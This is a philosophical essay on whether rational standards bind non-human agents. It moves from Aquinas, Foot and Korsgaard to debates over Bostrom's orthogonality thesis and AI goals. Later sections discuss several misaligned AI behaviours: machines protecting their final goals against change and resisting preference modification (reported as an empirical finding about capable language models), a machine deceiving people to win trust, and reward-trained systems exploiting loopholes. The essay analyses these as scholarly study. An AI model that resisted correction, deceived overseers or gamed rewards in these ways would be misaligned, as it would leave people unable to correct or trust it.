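An alien that spent forty years moving pebbles might have wasted its life, as the castaway seems to have done, or it might have missed nothing. Which is true depends on why knowledge and company are worth having. They might be good because of human nature, or good regardless of anyone's nature. Or an agent might be committed to certain standards just by being an agent.

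### Standards from human nature

Aquinas thought that the precepts of natural law bind everyone who shares human nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on natural law explains, he took a thing's good to be what completes or perfects it, which depends on what kind of thing it is. The good of an oak differs from the good of a dog. The precepts bind a person whatever he wants, because his good doesn't depend on his desires. But the account gives us no reason to think that human goods are also good for a creature with a different nature.

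Which standards would bind another rational creature depends on what it has in common with us. Aquinas thought human beings share some inclinations with everything that exists, such as the tendency to stay in existence, and others with animals, such as raising young. He thought our inclinations to know the truth and to live in society come from our being rational. He also believed in angels, which he described as intellects without bodies. Precepts about raising children would not apply to an angel, but precepts about truth might. The principle that good is to be done and pursued would also apply, since it covers any being that acts for an end.

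Thomas Hobbes's standards would not bind every intelligent agent. He held that the good is whatever people desire, and that human beings are alike enough that each of them, when healthy, aims above all to avoid violent death. He based his laws of nature on that aim, so they would give no guidance to an intelligent ant that didn't mind dying for its colony. His view also has difficulty explaining people who run into burning houses to save their children.

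Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson have defended modern versions of the Aristotelian view. In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson examines sentences like "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence describes how mayflies live rather than what most of them do, since most die before they can breed. We can use it to say what has gone wrong with a mayfly that fails to breed. Foot adds in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that the absence of a feature counts as a defect only if the feature plays a part in the creature's life. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head may not be defective, but an owl that can't see in the dark is, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack without joining the hunt.

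Foot argues that we evaluate the human will in the same way. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises lightly is defective as a human being. Foot could criticise the scholar on similar grounds, because human children depend on their parents for years.

The same behaviour might not be a defect in another species. A sea turtle buries her eggs and swims away, and nobody thinks she is a bad mother. If turtles became intelligent but kept living this way, a scholarly turtle who never thought about her young would not have the scholar's fault.

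That seems right about turtles, but cuckoos are a harder case. A cuckoo lays her egg in another bird's nest, and her chick pushes the host's eggs out. By the standards of its kind, a chick that leaves the other eggs alone is defective. Suppose an intelligent species reproduces like this, its hosts are intelligent too, and one female pities the hosts and stops laying. Foot's account seems to imply that she is defective.

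Foot could reply that a rational creature's good includes more than surviving and reproducing. She says that a person who chooses to have no children need not be choosing badly, and perhaps a cuckoo that could reason would also have other things to live for. But we would still need to know whether reason requires it to consider its hosts. If reason requires this however cuckoos live, the standard no longer comes from its nature as a cuckoo, and if the standard depends on how cuckoos live, it may not require this at all.

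A similar conflict can arise among human beings. Reviewing Murphy's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Chappell observes that if we understand flourishing purely in terms of evolutionary biology, one person's flourishing can conflict with another's, since food eaten by one is unavailable to the other. Chappell's answer is that human flourishing also involves culture, friendship and politics. But a theorist who includes these has to distinguish good forms of them from bad ones, which can't be done using zoology.

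John McDowell raises a further difficulty in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can now ask why it should join in when it could rest and share the meat later. Repeating that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer this question. Foot might call the wolf defective, and the wolf might agree but still not join the hunt.

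### Things made for a purpose

What kind of thing an artefact is depends largely on what its maker wanted it for. Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral* that we can judge a knife good without having any reason to do anything about it. We might even have a conclusive reason to destroy a perfect knife because somebody is using it as a weapon.

Suppose the maker of the paperclip machine wanted enough paperclips for an office. If the machine melts down surgical instruments, it is a bad machine, like an oven that burns every loaf. But if its maker was a fanatic who wanted everything turned into paperclips, it is an excellent machine. To find fault with it, we would have to criticise the maker's purpose, which would require some other standard.

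Even if an agent was made for a good purpose, that may not give it any reason to serve that purpose. Some parents have a child so that someone will take over the farm. If the child becomes a violinist instead, she isn't defective, and her parents' plan alone gave her no reason to farm. She has needs and abilities that don't come from the plan. It is unclear whether a manufactured agent would have a good of its own. An oak can thrive or sicken whether or not somebody planted it for timber, but a machine may do well or badly only in relation to what people want from it.

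Some natural law thinkers, including John Duns Scotus, Francisco Suárez and John Locke, held that human nature settles at least part of what the natural law requires, but that only a divine command makes it binding. A manufacturer's instructions don't seem to bind a machine in the same way. These thinkers believed that God has authority to command, and making something doesn't seem to confer such authority. The farmers' daughter, for example, would not be obliged to come home just because her parents ordered her to.

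### Values that hold whatever one's nature

Chappell remarks that Christians worship God because they think he is worthy of worship, not because it makes their lives go well. If some things merit a response because of what they are, their value may not depend on the nature of whoever responds to them. The natural law article calls this the Platonic view and lists Iris Murdoch and the legal philosopher Michael Moore among its few defenders. On this view, knowledge and beauty are simply good, and human nature determines only how much of them humans can achieve.

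An intelligent cuckoo would have different opportunities from ours, but the same values would apply to her. If her hosts' suffering is bad, she has a reason not to cause it, no matter how her species has always lived.

The values could guide her only if she could recognise them. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch argues that this takes attention. In her example, a woman thinks her son has married a common, silly girl, though she never shows it. Suspecting herself of snobbery and jealousy, she looks again and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and fresh. If she has discovered something, rather than just changed her taste, then a different kind of creature could perhaps discover it too. Actual cuckoos can't, and nobody blames them for it. A creature that has read that suffering is bad but has never felt anything is a harder case, because it can repeat the claim but we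 may doubt that it knows what the claim means.

Many philosophers find this view metaphysically extravagant, and it fits poorly with a tradition that meant to ground ethics in nature. Its defenders must also answer Street's doubt that evolved creatures could come to know such values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason, some realists think that truths about reasons reduce to truths the natural sciences could in principle study, while others consider them irreducible. Realists of the first kind avoid some of the metaphysics, but they have to find a natural fact that counts against the cuckoo's way of life even if nothing in a cuckoo's make-up responds to it.

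### Korsgaard's argument from agency

*Constitutivists* argue, without relying on this metaphysics, that some standards bind all agents because being an agent involves being subject to them. Korsgaard has developed the best-known version. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), she rejects Hume's picture of reason and passion as rival forces in favor of a model in which they have different functions, like the parts of a state with a constitution. A state acts when its government declares war, but not when a mob burns an embassy. Similarly, a person acts only when what she does comes from her as a whole.

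We can reconstruct her argument from this paper, from *Self-Constitution* (2009) and from *How We Can Be Free* (2024) roughly as follows:

1. An agent has to act, because even choosing to do nothing is a choice.
2. Her motives conflict, and she can't act on all of them. As Korsgaard says in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, however many things you want to do, you in fact do one of them rather than another.
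3. If her strongest motive simply won, the result would be something that happened in her. For it to be her own action, she must choose between her motives on a principle she accepts.
4. The principle must be general. If she accepted it for this occasion only, nothing would distinguish her from the impulse that was moving her.
5. The principle must also be her own law, so it can't get its authority from outside her will. For example, a law of keeping promises that rested only on God's command would bind only those who already had to obey God.
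6. A law that doesn't depend on any further law can be a law only because of its form, which means that it could hold for all rational beings.
7. So anyone who acts at all is committed to acting only on principles that she could will as laws for all rational beings. This is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative.

Since none of the argument's steps mentions human beings, the conclusion would hold for turtles, cuckoos, angels and any machine that is an agent. According to Korsgaard, a robber still acts even though he violates a standard that is part of what action is, but he does it badly, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a poor one.

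In *Practical reason and the unity of agency* (2011), Garnett has doubts about Korsgaard's argument for the fourth step. Korsgaard holds that a person without universal principles is a mere heap of impulses, as Chappell reports in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (2010). But a woman who considers tea and coffee, chooses tea, and leaves tomorrow's choice entirely open seems to have made a choice rather than been pushed by an impulse. Korsgaard can reply that the woman chose tea for some reason, which would apply again unless something relevant had changed. This is plausible, but it makes generality easy to achieve.

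The principle "Turn everything within reach into paperclips", for instance, is perfectly general. The machine could will that all rational beings act on it, even if that meant melting down the machine itself once the other metal ran out. To exclude this principle, Korsgaard has to show that an agent committed to laws it could will for everyone is also committed to laws that respect everyone. She has argued that reasons are public, so that one person's reasons have force for the others that person deals with. An intelligent cuckoo would probably dispute this. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard herself says that Kant still had to prove that morality is connected to autonomy, which is governing oneself by one's own principles.

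Kant didn't think that agency alone commits anyone to morality. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he imagines the most rational being in the world, who calculates how to get the greatest sum of what it wants and never suspects that there is a moral law. Korsgaard thinks he allowed for such a being because he mistakenly believed that the requirement to take the means to our ends gets its force from desire, so that only the moral law needed a special explanation. But a woman can want to be healthy without deciding to pursue health, and then she isn't required to exercise. On Korsgaard's view, the moral law and the requirement to take the means both come from the will. An agent becomes effective by taking the means to her ends, and she makes the effects her own by acting on her own principle.

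She seems to be right about desire, but Kant's calculating being may still be possible. It could decide on its ends, take the means to them, and settle conflicts by asking what would satisfy it most. It might regard that principle for choosing between motives as its own.

### Content to be a shmagent

David Enoch's objection would apply even if every step of Korsgaard's argument worked. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) imagines someone who accepts that agents must try to unify themselves but is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but without that aim. The rules of chess give people reasons only if they have reason to play. In an example from *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015), advancing the rook may be the correct move for a player whose building is about to collapse, but he should leave. Enoch argues that the standards of agency likewise give us reasons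 only if we have reason to be agents, so constitutivists must first show that we do.

Ferrero (2009) replies in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that nobody can step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, because considering reasons is something agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing to consider whether to go on. The shmagent who asks for a reason is already doing what he claims not to care about. There could be beings that really are indifferent to agency, but they wouldn't ask for reasons. If one merely recited the shmagent's speech, as a parrot could, that wouldn't challenge anyone's theory.

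Enoch then suggests that someone who cannot stop being an agent might still take part in agency under protest, as a prisoner might play chess at gunpoint. Ferrero answers that the prisoner is only pretending to play, but that nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one, because pretending is itself an intentional action.

But being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give its standards any authority, as Enoch has also pointed out. Silverstein thinks constitutivists shouldn't rely on the claim that agency is inescapable anyway, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. Trying to escape agency requires exercising it, but that doesn't make escape impossible, just as Silverstein can leave his office even though he has to be in it to leave.

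Silverstein separates two questions that Enoch's challenge conflates. The first is whether to remain an agent, which a soldier faces when deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade. The standards of agency can settle this question, and they keep their authority even if they require him to give up his life. The second is whether a being that isn't an agent has reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only beings that can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons. Coining the word "ractions" for whatever rocks do wouldn't show that there are reasons for ractions. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that agents can have reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

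This looks like a good defence against anyone who demands a reason, but it limits how far the standards reach. If an agent need only set ends and pursue them, Kant's calculating being is an agent, but the standards it must meet are weak. If an agent must also be committed to laws for all rational beings, the standards are demanding, but they may not apply to the calculating being. If they don't, then on Silverstein's view it would have no reasons at all.

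Ferrero doubts that something without the constitutive features of agency would resemble an agent for long. This is convincing if the missing feature is the ability to pursue ends, but less so if it is Korsgaard's universal law, since the calculating being could plan a voyage or negotiate a loan without it. Ferrero allows that imagining shmagents may still raise problems for particular accounts of agency, and Korsgaard's seems to be one of them.

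### Criticising an agent and giving it a reason

Saying that a standard binds an agent may mean that the agent is open to criticism by that standard, or that the agent has a reason, from its own point of view, to comply. Foot separated these claims in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), long before *Natural Goodness*. Her example is the rule of etiquette that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who thinks etiquette is silly, and his reply is incorrect if he breaks it, but he may have no reason to care. Foot thought at the time that morality might be similar, though she later changed her mind.

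McDowell's wolf is in the same position as this man. It falls short of a standard for wolves, but it may not care about anything that gives it a reason to hunt. Conversely, a turtle ambassador among human beings might make a show of feeding her young because she wants a treaty, although no standard for turtles requires it.

Foot's later account therefore makes it easier to criticise a creature than to give it a reason it would recognise. She tries to solve this problem by counting the ability to respond to such considerations as part of being a good human reasoner, but a wolf that doubts that it matters to be a good wolf may also doubt that it matters to reason as good wolves do.

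Someone who believes in independent values thinks that the cuckoo falls short of a standard and also that her hosts' suffering gives her a reason to stop, whether or not she cares. Williams would deny that she has this reason if no sound deliberation could lead her from her present motives to stopping. Externalists reject his restriction, but according to the practical reason entry, they typically agree that an agent who has a reason must be able to acquire a motive by reflecting on it. So if no amount of reflection could make a cuckoo care about her hosts, many externalists would have to explain in what sense she could acquire the motive, or admit that the suffering gives her no reason to stop. The suffering would still be bad, and the hosts could still object to what she does.

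Constitutivists try to show that the two claims are inseparable. If Korsgaard is right, the cuckoo can't dismiss the standard as merely a convention that others follow, because she relies on it whenever she acts. But this helps the hosts only if the standard requires some concern for them, and Korsgaard's argument is weakest in trying to show that it does.

The hosts can guard their nests without settling any of this, and they can call the cuckoo cruel by standards she doesn't share. But to persuade her, they have to find something she could come to see as a reason.

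## Would a highly capable artificial agent give up an unreasonable goal?

Host birds can guard their nests against a cuckoo, but people might not be able to stop a machine far more capable than they were. If it set out to turn everything into paperclips, they would have to hope that it came to see a reason not to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that we can't count on this, however clever the machine is.

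### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He compares intelligence and final goals to the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), and nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. One such agent counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another calculates digits of π forever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

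Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Parfit, for example, thinks it irrational not to care about one's pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on this, because someone with that indifference could still be an excellent planner. He adds that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will inevitably act on them, an agent could plan superbly but lack whatever ability it takes to understand them.

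Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, since a machine could then learn any number of facts without changing its goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might also have a mind so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

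The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so someone who accepts it can still call their goals unreasonable. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) take it to mean that any goal is as good as any other, but that doesn't follow. A brilliant chemist can become a poisoner, and nobody infers from this that poisoning people is as good as curing them. Likewise, although filling the world with paperclips is pointless, we can't conclude that no brilliant agent would do it.

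The thesis also leaves open which goals are likely. Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That separate claim looks less secure now that developers train their most capable systems on human writing.

### Could anyone build such an agent?

Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly, but Armstrong defends a narrower version at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent couldn't function, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He also sets aside the debate about moral truth, because he wants to know which motives people could program into a machine.

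Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run it, but we can imagine asking something like AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue a certain goal, G. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say that for some G, even this designer would fail. Armstrong adds that they must also say a human society would fail, even if it had a million years to work on the problem and a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless the society succeeded.

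For machines about as intelligent as people, Armstrong relies on the variety of human goals, which have included those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If one person ever had a goal, a machine with a similar mind could presumably have it too. People will do even more varied things as a means to an end. Someone with a gun to his head will file papers or walk dogs with great care, and his fear doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and his victim into a single program, in which one part checks progress towards G and threatens to erase the other if it doesn't work hard enough. This probably doesn't give the victim a new final goal, since it still only wants to survive. But the program as a whole would pursue G intelligently, which may be all that matters to anyone in its way.

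Armstrong's best argument about machines more intelligent than people concerns an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions about the world, including what would happen if somebody took a certain action. If we could build one, we could connect it to an ordinary machine whose goal is G. The machine would query the oracle to find which of its own options would best achieve G, and then take that option. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if superintelligent agents can't have certain goals, nobody can build an oracle that works for agents with those goals.

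An opponent could reply that a mind able to predict the result of any plan would have to understand suffering, and might then refuse to help. This objection isn't absurd, but it would have to hold for every possible predictor, including one that only prints its predictions. A weather forecast is as useful to a pirate as to a fisherman, and it is hard to see why better forecasts would be different.

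Armstrong also considers the idea that superintelligent machines would all converge on a few goals, whatever goals their designers gave them. He points out that designers who expected this would do everything they could to prevent it. For the idea to be true, convergence would have to happen despite their efforts, even in a machine that was improving itself and trying to keep its goal. Armstrong makes it hard to believe that intelligence would rule out many goals, though he doesn't claim to have proved that we could build a machine with any goal we like.

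### Does the argument for danger use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis is true in the sense Bostrom intended. They deny that it can do the work people want from it in the standard argument that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
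2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise is usually about *general* intelligence. Müller and Cannon quote a definition from Bostrom's later work, in which a superintelligence greatly outperforms human beings in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon therefore try reading the whole argument with each meaning in turn.

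Müller and Cannon find the second premise hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence. People think about their goals and sometimes change them, often on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder why they do it. A machine that surpassed human beings in almost everything should be able to do this too. To deny it, we would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they wouldn't, that they would never revise a goal after reflecting on it, or that they would revise it but not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon think human experience counts against all four claims.

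If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go, a board game, far better than any person, and they are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A Go program becomes dangerous only if it can consider the wider situation and work out that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of these things couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

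They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this comparison seems to help their opponents. The general gives up the battle because winning it was only a means to winning the war, and she could be superb at such decisions without ever asking whether the war was worth fighting. Likewise, a burglar who considers the alarm, the neighbours and the price of silver takes a wide view, but only to succeed at burglary. A program may need to look beyond the board to be dangerous, but it doesn't have to evaluate its final goal.

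Müller and Cannon also claim that a generally intelligent agent at least *could* evaluate its goal. They consider the objection that no goal is better than another, so there is nothing to reflect on, and reply that people who warn about the danger of such agents have neither stated nor defended this assumption. But those people don't need the assumption, because they can agree that turning humanity into paperclips is a terrible goal and worry that a machine would pursue it anyway.

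### Häggström's answer, case by case

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) considers the four possibilities in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He rejects the first, that a superintelligent machine couldn't reflect on its goals, because people can and the machine is supposed to surpass them. He also rejects the fourth, that the machine would adopt a new goal but go on acting for the old one. In AI research, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so such a machine wouldn't really have adopted the new goal.

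The second possibility is that the machine could reflect on its goals but wouldn't. Häggström replies that it would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, since that is part of planning well. He is unsure how often it would question its final goal. People do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligent machine would do it more than people. But the frequency might equally depend on the machine's design.

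He defends the third possibility, that the agent would reflect on its final goal but rarely change it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would still judge both goals by how many paperclips would result from adopting them. Keeping its current goal would usually result in more, so it would usually keep it. Bostrom had used the same reasoning to argue that almost any agent whose goal concerns the future has an instrumental reason to protect that goal from change.

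Häggström and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Häggström imagines a still more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems. It threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the paperclip machine rewrites its goal. The paperclip machine accepts because this will mean more paperclips. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others would trust it in a deal, or might already have a final goal of becoming compassionate. Williams would recognise this kind of deliberation, because in each case the agent changes its goal to satisfy something it already wants.

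The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been all along to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

This answer is too easy to defend. Suppose a woman spends twenty years in a convent and then leaves because she no longer thinks it is how she should live. She seems to have had one goal and given it up for another. We could say instead that her goal all along was to serve God until something better came up, but that would be a strange description of someone who meant her vows. Häggström later admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, which is the point in dispute. His argument does show what an agent would do if it judged every proposal, including proposals to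 change its goal, by one fixed standard, but it doesn't show that all highly capable agents would be like that.

Häggström also answers the complaint that there is no principled line between the thoughts a Go program can have and those it can't. A thought is accessible in a weak sense if the program can consider whether it is true, and in a strong sense if the program can conclude that it is true. The program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping it is better is false when both options lead to equally many wins. A more intelligent program would then be less likely to believe the claim, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

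But a program that had read what people write about promises would know that they don't use "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", so Häggström considers other meanings. If "worse" means that killing everyone breaks more of the Ten Commandments, or leaves less pleasure than suffering in the world, the program can find that out and still ask why it should care. He compares its steadfastness to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. We may well find the addict single-minded and resourceful, but few of us would call his behavior reasonable.

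### Finding a reason and being moved by it

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. On their view, if it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of a game, a program that understood this would know why it should stop. In *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd to suppose that a machine could master moral philosophy well enough to deceive us all and never use it to question its instructions. He allows that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

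Häggström points out that the realist needs three claims: that there are moral truths, that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who learns them must act on them. He calls the combination a tall order. Suppose a philosopher thinks it 70 per cent likely that there are moral truths, 50 per cent likely that every sufficiently intelligent agent would find them if they exist, and 50 per cent likely that an agent that found them would act on them. She should then give the combination a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18 per cent, even though she finds none of the claims especially far-fetched.

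In support of the second claim, realists often compare morality with mathematics. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, which is also not about anything one can see or touch, so they see no reason why it couldn't know moral truths too. One answer is that a paperclip machine that got its calculus wrong would build bad factories and soon find out, but a mistake about whether suffering matters would do its factories no harm. It is also much easier to show that a false mathematical claim leads to a contradiction than to show that Caligula's values do. If reasoning mainly makes an agent's views more coherent, a machine that starts out valuing paperclips may only come to pursue them more systematically. The realist can reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and sometimes lets us see that a thing is worthless. That is plausible about people, but it is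 unclear whether they see this because they are intelligent or because they already have human sympathies.

The third claim isn't much help even if it is true. Imagine a machine that has written the best book on ethics in any library to win people's trust, and goes on melting down their surgical instruments. A realist who thinks that moral understanding always moves us must say that the machine doesn't fully understand its own book. Perhaps it knows what people call wrong without seeing that these things *are* wrong. But then it could be extremely capable and still lack this understanding, as Bostrom allowed. The realist has only replaced a failure to act on moral understanding with a failure to understand.

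Arguments might still change such a machine's goals. Häggström says he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, but an ability that serves a goal can also undermine it. For example, a student who takes up ethics to win debates sometimes ends up convinced by the arguments. Whether a machine could change in the same way seems to depend on how its goals and reasoning interact, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover. Häggström also mentions an intermediate possibility, in which a machine's goals shift as it reflects and settle in one of several places, depending on where they started. Its designers would then need to start it near a good one.

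Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not be safe for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion, in *Superintelligence* (2014), of what would follow if maximizing pleasure were the right thing to do. Human brains are probably inefficient at producing pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something better at it. Bostrom suggests keeping just the Milky Way for ourselves. Müller and Cannon also accept that a superintelligent being might have good arguments for human extinction, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

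### Designing agents that assess their goals

If intelligence won't reliably correct a bad goal, designers could try to build machines that will. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the problem to how intelligence is defined. Many researchers assume that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has, which the paper calls the instrumentality thesis. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard this assumption as a choice that reflects values. We could instead count the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and build machines that object when someone gives them a bad goal.

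On this definition, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be fully intelligent. But it would be just as dangerous, because redefining intelligence doesn't change what the machine does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more persuasive about what researchers should try to build. If researchers measure only how well a machine achieves the goals it receives, they will probably get machines that can't question those goals. The alternative is risky too, since a machine able to reject its owner's bad orders could also reject good ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present this as a question about what kind of machine we want, and we can't answer it without some view of which goals a machine should object to.

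The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* goes further and argues that rational people don't have final goals. They take part in *practices*, such as mathematics or friendship, which have their own standards of good and bad action. The essay sums up the idea as promoting x "x-ingly". A mathematician who cares about the field promotes it by doing excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more of it. She doesn't bribe journals to publish her friends, even if she thinks this would help. Similarly, someone who cares about honesty tries to make himself and others more honest by honest means.

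The essay proposes that an agent like this choose the action with the highest total score on two scales. The first measures how honest the action is, and the second measures how much honesty to expect from the agent later as a result. Both scales have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. A lie that would make the agent as honest as possible for the rest of its life scores 0 + 3 = 3, while a plain truth that changes nothing scores 10 + 0 = 10. The agent therefore won't tell the lie, but it may prefer a slightly evasive answer that scores 8 + 3 = 11. By contrast, an agent that maximised the total honesty in its life would lie whenever it expected the lie to lead to enough honesty later.

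This rule resembles a second-order principle, because it limits how an agent may pursue something without specifying what else to value. It would rule out some of the worst ways of pursuing good ends. But it doesn't identify which practices are good, and Caligula could follow it by promoting cruelty in cruel ways. The Gradient says some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. It also describes a machine on Mars that offers marriage counselling to one couple, and asks what would stop the machine from using up the Earth to become a better counsellor. The essay answers that virtues such as kindness and honesty must govern every other practice. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about how to treat other people that doesn't come from the practice of counselling.

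Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that machines follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of maximising what their users or humanity as a whole prefer. They think everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. An assistant might then help the pump collector catalogue his pumps but refuse to help him dismantle the town's waterworks, even though he is its user. The proposal resembles Scanlon's idea of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, in that both concern being reasonable towards others. It doesn't require the assistant to see any reason for the norms. But people must still judge which norms are acceptable, since a society could give a machine the role of prison guard and agree on cruel norms for it.

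### Can a language model separate its values from its knowledge?

These proposals assume that machines don't acquire reasonable values by default. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely do. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict how a text will continue. The writers mostly took ordinary morality for granted, so the models pick up human values along with facts. Heylighen says a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

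Heylighen also argues that an agent devoted to a single goal couldn't cope with the real world. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers to a question. No computer could examine them all, so an agent needs a way to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant. This is a version of the *frame problem*. According to Heylighen, people solve it with many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention and limit one another. Someone eager to reach a berry bush, for instance, turns back when a twig snaps behind him. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would, on this view, have too many possibilities to consider.

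An agent needs a sense of relevance, but it can have one without sharing our values. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, so they learn which positions tend to lead to a win, and this doesn't require any concern for their opponents. A paperclip machine could learn to notice steel prices and approaching hurricanes in the same way, and it could be alert to snapping twigs because damage would slow production.

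The argument from training is better, but it doesn't show that the resulting values will be reasonable. The human writing that models learn from also includes crime novels and manuals for torturers, and in some contexts the most plausible next step is terrible. Developers also train many models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Heylighen himself describes how machines trained on rewards exploit loopholes to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Even a model that inherited only real human goals might inherit those of the scholar who lets his child go hungry. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so it can be true even if every machine built from human writing is kind.

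### What language models prefer

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences in the first place. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, switching the order in which the options appeared. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome *x* as varying around an average μₓ, with a variance σₓ² that measures how much it varies. The predicted chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

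*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

Here Φ converts the size of the gap into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent if the averages are equal, and about 84 per cent if they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1.

A formula like this can't fit the answers well if the preferences form a cycle, as the traveller's do. Mazeika and colleagues found that it fitted more capable models better. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. These models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. More capable models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, as Bostrom's argument about protecting goals would lead us to expect.

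Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that later ones have surpassed, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

It isn't clear how seriously to take these results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express in surveys about cultural values can change a great deal with the question format. A forced choice between two groups of people also doesn't let a model answer that their lives matter equally, so a slight leaning can look like a firm rule. And a model that answers questions consistently may not act on its answers when given a task.

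Even if the exchange rate is real and GPT-4o would apply it with perfect consistency, that wouldn't make it reasonable to count one Japanese life as worth ten American ones. A model with the opposite preferences could be just as coherent, as with Hume's man and his neighbour. To criticise either model, we need a principle such as Finnis's ban on arbitrary preferences among persons.

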